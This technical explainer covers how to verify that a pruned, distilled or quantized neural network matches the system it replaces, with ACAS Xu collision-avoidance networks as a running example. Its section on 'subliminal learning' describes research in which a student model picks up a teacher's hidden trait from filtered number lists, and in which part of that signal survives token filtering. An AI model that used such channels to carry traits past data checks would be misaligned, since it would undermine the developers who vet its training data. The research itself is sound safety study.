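A single neuron shows the advantage. Suppose the original computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, the replacement computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.9x)$, and $x$ lies between −1 and 1. A program that analyzes them separately calculates that the original's output lies between 0 and 2 and the replacement's between 0 and 1.9. From those ranges alone, the original could output 2 while the replacement outputs 0, so the program can't rule out a gap of 2.

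Both neurons receive the same $x$, though, so that gap can't occur. Before the ReLU step, the two values differ by $2x-1.9x=0.1x$, which is never more than 0.1 in size. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1, and they reach that maximum at $x=1$.

The same reasoning works for later layers. If $u$ and $v$ are the two networks' values going into a layer with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and added constants $b_1$ and $b_2$, the difference coming out (before ReLU) is

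$$(W_1u+b_1)-(W_2v+b_2)=W_1(u-v)+(W_1-W_2)\,v+(b_1-b_2).$$

The right-hand side contains the difference so far, the difference between the weights and the difference between the constants. All three are small if the networks are similar. Suppose the next layer multiplies by 3 in the original and 2.9 in the replacement. The difference is then at most $3\times0.1+0.1\times1.9=0.49$. Calculating each network's range separately, 0 to 6 and 0 to 5.51, would only show that the difference is at most 6.

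VeryDiff, the program by Teuber and colleagues, does this with *zonotopes*. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of unknown quantities between −1 and 1. Several values can share an unknown, so a zonotope captures how they vary together. In the one-neuron example, replacing separate ranges with separate zonotopes therefore lowers the bound on the gap from 2 to 1.05. The bound is no lower because each network's ReLU step has to be approximated, and each approximation adds its own unknown error. VeryDiff keeps a third zonotope for the difference itself, which gives the exact answer of 0.1 in this example.

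If the result is still too loose, VeryDiff cuts the input region in half and tries each half separately. It is not guaranteed to finish, but any proof it reports is valid for exact arithmetic. Like the other equivalence tools that Teuber and colleagues compared it with, it does not thoroughly account for rounding errors on a real computer.

### Why the two networks need similar weights

Differential verification compares the neurons in matching positions, and this only helps if they do nearly the same job. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with their neurons in a different order. Here is a small example, again with $x$ between −1 and 1:

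| | Hidden neuron 1 | Hidden neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
| Replacement | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | neuron 2 − neuron 1 |

Both networks output $x$, so their outputs never differ. A program that compares the networks by position, using simple ranges, calculates that the hidden neurons can differ by 1 and the output weights by 2. The formula for the next layer then gives a bound of 4 on the output difference, while analyzing the networks separately would have given a bound of 2.

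A student network that starts from its own random weights is likely to have this problem, because ordinary training doesn't put its neurons in the same order as the teacher's. The student may also have a different number of layers, which VeryDiff doesn't support. A lookup table has no weights or layers to subtract. Differential verification therefore can't compare ACAS Xu's tables with the networks trained on them, although it can compare one of those networks with a smaller version.

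*Pruning*, which removes neurons or connections from a trained network, suits the method because the remaining weights start out unchanged. The removed neurons can be treated as neurons that always output zero, so every neuron in the old network still has a counterpart in the new one. Lowering the precision of the weights works for the same reason. The method still works after some further training, but its advantage shrinks as the weights of the two networks become less alike. Teuber and colleagues measured this on small networks that identify varieties of rice. When the total difference between the weights was below 20, the method made the typical proof more than 100 times faster. When it was above 100, most of that speedup was lost.

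The same technique can compare one network's outputs on two slightly different inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove that small changes to an input don't alter a high-confidence answer. This matters for a replacement fed by imperfect sensors, because noise can change the network's input, and proving that the old and new systems agree on identical inputs doesn't cover that case.

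### What VeryDiff could prove

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on pairs of networks made by pruning and compared it with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verification program. Each query checked whether one pair was equivalent on one input region.

| Networks | Kind of equivalence | Queries | VeryDiff: proved | VeryDiff: disagreement found | α,β-CROWN: proved | Median speedup of VeryDiff |
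|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Epsilon, 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 153 | 121 | 15 times |
| Handwritten digits | Epsilon, 1.0 | 701 | 352 | 62 | 175 | 517 times |
| Particle classification at CERN | Delta-top-1 | 1,600 | 77 | 1,427 | 18 | 325 times |

The speedups cover only queries that both programs solved. The speedup for digits may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN was set to spend 80% of its time on an optional refinement step. α,β-CROWN also found more disagreements on the digits than VeryDiff did, 110 against 62.

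VeryDiff settled all but three of the ACAS Xu queries within its limit of two minutes each, and in half of them it found that the pruned network was not equivalent. Teuber and colleagues had already left out the queries that failed at the centre of the region, so the rest weren't obvious failures. Removing 5–30% of a network's neurons often changed at least one cost by 0.05 or more somewhere in the region.

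For the digits, VeryDiff proved 352 of the 701 queries when it tracked the difference between the two networks, and 23 when it didn't. The queries allowed raw scores to differ by up to 1.0, which is small enough to preserve every answer with a confidence of at least 88.1%. Each proof covers only small changes to a particular image, so a network can pass for all 100 images in the test and still disagree with the original on an image that looks nothing like them.

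The networks for CERN, the particle physics laboratory, sort jets of particles into five classes. They would have to run on special hardware that filters data while the collider is operating, so small networks are valuable. Teuber and colleagues removed 10–50% of the neurons from four networks and trained the smaller networks a little more, which gave 40 pairs. They tested each pair on five regions of different sizes and at eight confidence thresholds, from 50% to 99.99999%. The largest regions reached three standard deviations from the average input, so some of these proofs cover far more of the possible inputs than the proofs for digits do.

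Of the 1,600 queries, VeryDiff proved 77, refuted 1,427 and left 96 unsettled after ten minutes each. Many of the refutations are unsurprising because pruning had badly damaged some of the networks. One network's accuracy fell from about 75% to 35% when it lost 30% of its neurons, though others kept their accuracy. In one of the better results, VeryDiff took five minutes to prove that a network that had lost 10% of its neurons was equivalent to the original wherever the original's confidence was at least 90%. Without tracking the difference between the networks, it had covered only 19% of the region after ten minutes.

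Tracking the difference mainly made these proofs faster and allowed only a few more. VeryDiff proved 77 of the CERN queries with it and 73 without it. Proofs at thresholds very close to 100% were often easy with or without tracking, because they cover so few inputs.

For plain top-1 equivalence, tracking the difference didn't help. On one set of 2,400 queries about digits, VeryDiff proved 1,433 without it and 1,401 with it. Knowing that two networks are close is only useful if the reference network's leading answer is ahead by more than that lead could shrink in the replacement. Suppose VeryDiff has shown that the lead over a rival can shrink by at most 0.2. Under top-1 equivalence, the reference network's lead could be almost zero, so the replacement's lead could be −0.2 and the proof fails. If the reference network must be at least 90% confident, its lead is 2.2 or more, so the replacement's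 lead is at least 2.0.

### Weaker guarantees

The networks in these proofs are tiny by current standards. The largest CERN network has 160 hidden neurons. For larger networks, or for replacements known to disagree with the old system in a few cases, engineers can accept a weaker guarantee.

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) proves that the two networks stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other on at least a certain share of inputs, rather than on all of them. It tracks the difference between the networks to get simple upper and lower limits on that difference for each input. It then assumes a distribution of inputs and calculates how often those limits could exceed $\varepsilon$. For example, it might prove that the networks stay within 0.5 of each other on at least 99% of inputs in a region. The method can tell apart a compressed network that exceeds $\varepsilon$ on 0.5% of inputs and one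 that exceeds it on 10%, while a proof covering all inputs would fail for both.

The guaranteed share of inputs can be far below the true one. In an example by Li and colleagues, $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the difference between the networks lies between $0.09x-0.45$ and $0.03x+0.40$. An older formula guarantees that the difference stays within 0.5 on 13.9% of inputs. Their formula, which takes the spread of the values into account, guarantees 23.6%. This example is simple enough to solve exactly. The upper limit never exceeds 0.43, and the lower limit drops below −0.5 only when $x$ is less than about −0.56, so the difference stays within 0.5 on at least 77.8% of inputs. General formulas are useful when there are hundreds of input variables, because an exact calculation is then much harder.

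The guarantee also depends on the assumed distribution of inputs. If a program treats every part of the region as equally likely, a 99% guarantee could leave out the 1% of inputs that the system receives most often.

Proofs at the scale of language models are possible when the two systems are meant to be the same model. Developers often have one program that defines a model and another that runs it faster using the same weights. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents a tool called Emerge that compares such programs. Emerge represents each program as a network of mathematical operations and looks for steps that produce the same values in a trial run. It then tries to justify each match with a general rule, much as someone might show that $a(b+c)$ equals $ab+ac$ without trying any numbers. One rule it found is that two differently named operations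 give the same result if one receives its table of weights with rows and columns swapped.

Emerge compares formulas instead of exploring ranges of inputs, so model size matters much less. It matched two versions of GPT-2 in 11 seconds and two versions of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model in just under six minutes. It also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems, including a setting in GPT-2 that some versions silently ignored.

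The result is only a partial proof, however. A solver proves the rules for basic arithmetic and for rearranging data, but some operations, including a language model's attention step, are specialized programs whose inner workings Emerge can't analyze. It tests the rules for those operations on random inputs instead. The method also works only if both programs use the same weights in the same formula, so it can check a rewritten model but not a retrained or distilled one.

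### What random testing can establish

Random testing works for any two systems that can run on the same inputs, however they are built. It can put an upper bound on how often they disagree, but it can't prove that they always agree.

Suppose the true rate of disagreement is $p$. The chance of seeing no disagreements in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

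$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests with no disagreements, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate of disagreement is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 such tests, the limit is about 0.03%.

Even so, 0.03% of a table with 90 million states is 27,000 states. Lowering the limit to a single state would take 270 million random tests, three times as many as checking every state once. Random testing is therefore a poor choice for a table that a computer can go through in a minute or two. It makes more sense for images or text, where nobody can list all the inputs.

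The limit only holds for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose engineers pick states uniformly at random from a table in which 5% of the entries call for a turn. About 500 of their 10,000 tests will involve a turn. If none of those 500 shows a disagreement, the limit on the rate of disagreement for turn states is about 0.6%. All of the 27,000 possible disagreements could be in turn states. Running 10,000 tests on turn states alone, again with no disagreements, would lower their limit to 0.03%.

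The tests also have to be new to the network, so engineers who retrain it to fix a disagreement need to draw a fresh set. If they rerun the same 10,000 tests, a clean result no longer supports the $3/n$ limit, because they have adjusted the network to pass those tests.

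## Why do distilled networks differ from their teachers?

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs, but the two usually still disagree on some inputs. One reason is that a limited set of training examples doesn't determine what the student does on other inputs. Another is that the student often doesn't match the teacher exactly even on those examples, including when it has the same design and could match perfectly.

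### The distillation loss

Distillation turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, but first divides each raw score $z$ by a number $\tau$, called the *temperature*:

$$p_j(\tau)=\frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}.$$

Suppose a teacher's scores for "cat", "dog" and "truck" are 6, 4 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 4, they are 55%, 33% and 12%. The higher temperature gives the student more information about how the teacher ranks the unlikely answers.

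The loss compares the student's probabilities $p^S$ with the teacher's probabilities $p^T$ at the same temperature:

$$L_{\text{distill}}=-\tau^2\sum_j p^T_j(\tau)\,\log p^S_j(\tau).$$

It is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The factor $\tau^2$ makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. Developers often add the ordinary loss for the correct labels, which gives

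$$L=(1-w)\,L_{\text{labels}}+w\,L_{\text{distill}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on the teacher. With $w=1$, the student learns only from the teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, used that setting for their main experiments because they wanted to know how well a student can copy a teacher, whether or not the teacher is right.

### Measuring how well a student copies

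*Fidelity* is how closely a student matches its teacher, as distinct from how often it is right. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which compares only the top answers. A second measure, the *KL divergence*, compares all of the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_j p^T_j\,\log\frac{p^T_j}{p^S_j}.$$

The KL divergence between teacher and student is zero when their probabilities are identical, and researchers usually report its average over many inputs. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40% and the student gives them 90% and 10%, the top answer is the same but the divergence is 0.31. If the teacher gives 51% and 49% and the student gives 49% and 51%, the top answer changes but the divergence is only 0.0008.

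A high agreement rate doesn't prove that the student learned anything from its teacher, because two accurate networks agree whenever both are right. Suppose two networks have accuracies $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the higher. They are both right on at most a share $b$ of the inputs, so on at least $a-b$ of the inputs the first is right and the second is wrong. They must disagree on all of those, which gives a ceiling:

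$$\text{agreement}\le 1-|a-b|.$$

The rate at which the two networks agree is also at least $a+b-1$, because they are both right on at least that fraction of the inputs.

Stanton and colleagues give the example of three separately trained networks with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first can agree with the third on 50–60% of inputs, and the second can agree with the third on 70–80%. The second therefore looks like a better copy of the third than the first does, although neither is a copy.

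A student network may agree with its teacher because it imitates the teacher or because both are good at the task. Researchers can separate the two by training a control student the same way from a different teacher. If the teacher's own student agrees with it on 85% of inputs and the control student on 60%, the 25-point difference comes from imitation. If the control student reaches 84%, most of the agreement comes from both networks being good at the task. In many of the experiments by Stanton and colleagues, the control students agreed with the teacher nearly as often as its own students did.

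### Too little data or failed training?

Distillation can work almost perfectly on an easy task. Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on only 200 images of handwritten digits, so its accuracy was just 84–86%. They then trained an identical network on the first one's outputs for up to about 700,000 images of handwritten characters. The student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. A student that got every digit right would have agreed with the teacher on at most 86%, so this one had copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

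Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. When the teacher and student were both ResNet-56 networks, which are larger, they agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 computer-generated images. The student was sometimes more accurate than its teacher, so it cannot have matched the teacher exactly. With a teacher that averaged five such networks, the best agreement was 86%.

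The student's size couldn't be the main cause of the mismatch, since a student with the teacher's architecture can represent everything the teacher computes. Larger students did little better, and the mismatch also appeared with another architecture, a larger image dataset and a text task.

Two explanations remained. If the student has too little data, it should match its teacher on the training examples but differ on new ones. If training itself is failing, the student should differ on the training examples too.

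Stanton and colleagues first tried giving the student more varied data. The 86% came from blending pairs of images, but simple crops and mirror images gave 84.5% at the same temperature. They also split the photographs in half, trained the teacher on one half, and trained students on that half, the other half or both. Using photographs that the teacher hadn't trained on improved fidelity only slightly, and the best agreement was about 85%.

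The researchers then measured how often students agreed with their teachers on the students' own training data. With crops and mirror images alone, a ResNet-56 student matched its ResNet-56 teacher on almost every training image. Agreement fell to 95% with the 50,000 generated images and to 60% with a combination of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes. Both explanations are therefore partly right. Adding examples helps to specify what the student should do on new inputs, but it also makes the teacher harder to match on the training examples.

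A small network, ResNet-20, couldn't match a teacher with the same architecture, even on lightly altered training images. The student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training data after the usual 300 passes and on 83% after 5,000. Training didn't find a perfect solution even though one existed, since the student could have had exactly the same weights as the teacher.

To see why, Stanton and colleagues started students at a mixture of the teacher's final weights $\theta_T$ and random weights $\theta_R$:

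$$\theta_{\text{start}}=\lambda\,\theta_T+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_R.$$

When $\lambda$ was 0.25 or less, the trained student still disagreed with the teacher about as much as before. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. The loss forms a landscape with many separate valleys, and training moves a network downhill. A student that starts at random weights settles in a poor valley, while one that starts close enough to the teacher reaches the teacher's valley.

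Starting students from the weights that the teacher had *before* training didn't help. They agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students with random starting weights.

Pruned networks have an advantage over distilled ones because they keep most of the teacher's trained weights, and so start close to a set of weights with low loss. A student with different layers can't copy those weights, and a network that replaces a lookup table has no trained weights to copy.

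### Copying the teacher's errors

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) studied the same question on a much larger scale in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. They trained 4,189 models on images, sounds and text and compared distilled students with two kinds of control. One control was trained only on the correct labels, starting from the teacher's initial weights but with the data in a different order. The other used the distillation loss with an uninformative target that gave every answer the same probability.

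Distillation brought students almost no closer to their teacher when the teacher had memorized its training data. One image classifier, a ResNet-50, classified 99.98% of its training images correctly. Its students disagreed with it on 15.1% of test images, and controls trained only on the labels disagreed with it on 15.3%. On the training images, such a teacher's outputs are nearly the same as the labels, so training on them adds little to training on the labels.

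When the researchers trained the teacher on distorted images, it got only 84% of its training images right, though its test accuracy improved. With this teacher, distillation cut disagreement from 19.6% to 13.6%. Most of the extra agreement was on images the teacher got wrong, where its students agreed with it about 12 percentage points more often than the best control did. The gain on images it got right was far smaller. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the gains were up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong and just over 2 where it was right.

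The loss function helps to explain this. At a temperature of 1, if $k$ is a wrong answer, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's score for $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^S_k}=p^S_k-w\,p^T_k.$$

Training therefore pulls the student's probability for the wrong answer towards $w$ times the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong answer 70% probability and the right one 30%. With $w=0.9$, the student's target is 63% for the wrong answer and 37% for the right one, so it copies the mistake. With $w=0.5$, the targets are 35% and 65%, so the right answer gets the higher probability.

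Mason-Williams and colleagues also planted a mistake by training a teacher language model on a copy of the Shakespeare text in which they had changed every "the" to "tha". In a test where the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times, students with $w=0.9$ wrote it 436 times on average, students with $w=0.5$ wrote it 199 times, and controls trained only on the labels wrote it about 106 times.

Mason-Williams and colleagues call the tendency to copy mistakes a safety concern, which is reasonable if the aim is an accurate student. But if the teacher is a reference system whose every output counts as correct, engineers want the student to copy its "mistakes" too. Even a perfect copy can show a larger gain in agreement on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers. Suppose a control agrees with the teacher on 90% of the inputs the teacher gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. A perfect copy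 would gain 10 points on the first group and 40 on the second, because the second had more room to improve.

The controls also raise doubts about why distillation improves accuracy. When the teacher was trained on distorted images, the best distilled students reached 64.4%, but students trained on the uninformative target reached 65.7%. Much of the benefit can therefore come from discouraging overconfident answers, which doesn't require a teacher. In the Shakespeare model, however, distillation gave the best accuracy.

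### Same answers by a different route

A language model writes many words before its final answer, so a student can match the teacher's answer without matching its reasoning. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen and LLaMA models into students with 0.5–7 billion parameters. Distillation improved the smallest Qwen student's mathematics results by about 10% compared with ordinary training but barely helped the largest.

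The study measured how often students and teachers agreed on final answers and, separately, how closely their written reasoning matched, using BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words two texts have in common. Distillation brought the students' reasoning closer to the teacher's, but students whose reasoning was closer weren't noticeably more accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation between reasoning similarity and accuracy was 0.01. On another set, MultiArith, students that agreed more often with their teacher's final answers tended to do worse.

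BLEU compares wording, so these results are weaker evidence about reasoning. To multiply 12 by 15, a teacher might add 120 and 60 while a student adds 150 and 30. Both methods are correct, but the texts share few words. Ramesh and colleagues tried another measure, meant to compare meaning, and it ranked the students almost exactly as BLEU did. Either way, a good score on final answers doesn't show that the student has kept the teacher's method, and a different method could fail on different problems.

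### Compressed language models with unchanged accuracy

Developers often make a language model smaller by *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The smaller model keeps roughly the original weights, so it avoids the problem of starting in the wrong valley of the loss landscape. Some of its answers still change, and measuring its accuracy may not reveal the changes.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) sorts questions into four groups according to whether the original and compressed models get them right:

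| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | $p_{11}$ | $p_{10}$ |
| **Original wrong** | $p_{01}$ | $p_{00}$ |

Let $p_{11}$ be the share of questions both models answer correctly, $p_{10}$ the share only the original answers correctly, and $p_{01}$ the share only the compressed model answers correctly. The original's accuracy is $p_{11}+p_{10}$ and the compressed model's is $p_{11}+p_{01}$, so the two are equal whenever $p_{10}=p_{01}$. If both models are 80% accurate, up to 20% of the questions could be answered correctly only by the original, and another 20% only by the compressed model. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposes reporting *flips*, the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

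Measured changes are usually smaller than that worst case. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) stored a model's weights in four bits each and asked it 9,000 yes-or-no questions about images. Its accuracy hardly changed, but 265 answers (2.9%) differed from the original model's. That may not matter to a user who only wants good answers, but for software that relies on the old model's exact outputs, each changed answer is a departure from the specification.

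Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of changes from their effect. If the models differ in correctness on $v$ of $N$ questions, and a share $f$ of those changes are improvements, then

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}+\frac{v\,(2f-1)}{N}.$$

Suppose 60 of 1,000 results change. If half of the changes are improvements and half are mistakes, the score stays the same. If only a third are improvements and the rest are mistakes, it falls by 2 percentage points.

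Four researchers affiliated with ByteShape tested 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another. Among the 17 versions of the first model that stayed closest to the original, the KL divergence had no correlation with the overall benchmark score, but a correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed results. The second model showed the same pattern less strongly, with correlations of −0.24 and 0.55. In this range, the KL divergence helps estimate how much a model has changed, but it is nearly useless for judging whether the model got better or worse. ByteShape publishes one of the versions tested, though the finding doesn't favour any particular version.

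Developers also can't safely compare KL figures from different texts. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. Felicio ran each copy on the same text as its original and counted how often the most likely next word or word fragment changed.

For small alterations, the number of changes grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence at each position, but published figures average the divergence itself. Suppose one text has a divergence of 0.0025 at each of 100 positions, and another has 0.25 at one position and zero at the other 99. Both average 0.0025, but the square roots average 0.05 in the first text and 0.005 in the second, so the first should have about ten times as many changes.

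Felicio recommends the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. Across the 802 copies, the share of changed choices was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation, so with an average of 0.02, around 2% of choices would change. When developers can run both models, Felicio advises counting the changed choices instead.

Even an exact count of the changes doesn't measure their effect on accuracy. Felicio compressed one model in two ways that produced nearly the same rate of changes on a set of mathematics problems, but one version lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

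### Traits that the training data don't show

A student can also pick up a trait that seems to have nothing to do with its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard replies that contain anything except numbers and train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, its answer is "cat" more often than it was before training.

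Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. A short calculation shows why that could matter. Suppose both start with the same weights and a small change $\delta$ gives the teacher its trait. On the number lists, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

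$$\delta^{\top}\!\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the student against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the training data are about. If the student starts from a different model, its outputs respond differently to changes in its weights, and the argument no longer holds. The argument also covers only small changes, which may be why a shared starting point made no difference in Stanton and colleagues' experiments, where the teachers had been trained all the way from random weights.

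Later work casts doubt on how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models with publicly available weights. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. The *rank* of the correction limits how complicated it can be. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

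The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. Before training, one model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time with the same opening instructions as in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no opening instructions. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile. However, Cloud and colleagues had found it consistently in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies to those models.

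Filtering the data more carefully may not remove the trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that five tokens (words or word fragments) in each example account for roughly 70% of the difference that the trait makes to how likely the text is. Researchers can exclude such tokens from training, but some of the trait's signal survives. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a measure of the trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000. Leaving out the first token in each example on which the teacher and the untrained student differed lowered those figures only to 1.1 and 7.1.

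Testing a replacement only on number lists would not reveal a change in how it responds to questions about animals. The student's behaviour on those questions changed even though no example mentioned animals.

### What a complete table fixes

A distilled network can match its teacher on every input in a test set and still differ from it on other inputs. For example, the functions $f(x)=0$ and $g(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ agree at every whole number but differ by 1 halfway between them. If $g$ were tested as a copy of $f$ using only whole numbers, it would get a perfect score no matter how many were tested.

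Similar gaps occur in practice when two features nearly always appear together. If almost every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, a teacher that recognizes cows by their shape and a student that relies on the grass will agree on most photographs but disagree about a cow on a beach. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested teachers trained to avoid such shortcuts and found that, in many cases, their students relied on the shortcuts more than the teachers did. Starting the student from the teacher's weights was one of three remedies that helped.

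A finite table removes this problem if the system receives only inputs that are in the table, because training and testing can then cover all of them.

The table doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. The 2016 network by Julian and colleagues still gave a different advisory from its own table in about 2% of states. A shortage of examples can't explain the errors at the table's grid points. The network may have been too small to represent the table exactly, or training may have missed weights that would have worked. The ResNet-20 experiments show that training can fail to find a perfect solution even when one exists, and that much longer training may bring only a small improvement.

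Training also reduces an average loss over all the table's entries, so it can produce a wrong advisory in a rare state if that slightly improves the outputs in many common ones. Engineers can list every such error when they have a complete table, but a student that handles photographs or text may have errors that no test has found.

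## Does agreement on single inputs make the whole system safe?

A collision-avoidance system's outputs affect its later inputs. It advises a turn, the aircraft turns, and a second later the system receives a new distance and new angles. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. If the replacement's advisory differs from the reference system's even once, the aircraft may enter a state it would never have reached under the reference system, and the rest of the encounter can differ too.

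ACAS Xu also has a more direct feedback loop, because its previous advisory is an input that helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next. A wrong advisory therefore changes both the aircraft's path and which network computes the next advisory.

One wrong advisory may do little harm. If the table calls for a strong turn and the network gives a weak one for a single second, the aircraft's heading will be off by 1.5 degrees. If nothing corrects it, an aircraft flying at 200 feet per second will be about 314 feet out of place a minute later. That is a large error when a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. But if the next advisory makes up the missing turn, the aircraft ends up only a few feet from where it would have been.

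### How disagreements add up

Suppose a network disagrees with its table on 1% of steps, and each step is independent of the others. The chance of at least one disagreement in 100 steps is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

ACAS Xu issues an advisory every second, so 100 steps take less than two minutes.

In a real encounter the steps aren't independent. The aircraft's state changes only a little each second, so disagreements tend to come in runs. If each run lasts ten steps and the overall rate is still 1%, there is one run per 1,000 steps on average, and the chance of meeting a run in 100 steps falls to about 10%. But an encounter that meets one has ten wrong advisories in a row, which is harder to correct than a single wrong advisory.

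Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much such deviations can cost. Imitation learning means training a system to copy an expert's actions, and here the expert is the reference system. Suppose a task lasts $H$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's action with probability $\varepsilon$. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the result, the learner's extra cost is at most about

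$$\min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}.$$

The square appears because an early mistake can spoil every later step. If the first deviation comes at step $t$, it can add a cost of 1 to each of the $H-t+1$ steps from there to the end. The chance that it comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so the expected extra cost is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, this is about 5 for a task of 100 steps and about 20 for a task of 200, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it. The sum doesn't require the steps to be independent.

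The bound assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, as a lookup table does. It also requires $\varepsilon$ to be the error rate in the states the expert visits, which can differ from the error rate over all grid points. It describes the worst case, in which the learner never recovers from its first mistake.

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that Ross and Bagnell also showed that the quadratic bound can't be improved for plain copying of the expert's actions if only the error rate is known. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors seem to compound less when states and actions come from a fixed list, and changing the loss can sometimes remove the penalty for longer tasks. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning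 when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physical system that is stable on its own.

If the reference system still runs, engineers can let the replacement act in a simulator, record the states it reaches, and check what the old system would have done in each. Ross and Bagnell proposed a similar kind of training, in which control passes gradually from the expert to the learner over several rounds. They proved stronger guarantees for this method and got better results in two video games. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, methods that keep querying the expert do no better than plain copying.

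### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions in a closed loop. They made the problem as easy for the networks as they reasonably could by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real conditions are much harder, so the system should at least be safe under these.

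Their method rounds the state of the encounter before running the network, as Jia and Rinard had done for single inputs. It then searches backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into small groups, by position, heading, speeds, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are changing altitude relative to each other. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This calculation is exact, because the previous advisory fixes how the aircraft was turning.
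3. Round those earlier states and run the networks on them. Discard any state in which the networks would not have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from the states that remain.

If no states remain, that group of collisions can't happen in the rounded system. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where ACAS Xu is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. Bak and Tran then replayed that start without rounding. If the aircraft didn't collide, they made the rounding finer and searched again.

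The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also happened without rounding. Bak and Tran describe four cases in detail.

| Own aircraft's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still passed within 309 feet |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft had already cleared the intruder's path, and the network turned it back |
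| 964 | 1,198 | The network kept ordering right turns until the end; the aircraft passed within 499 feet |
| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

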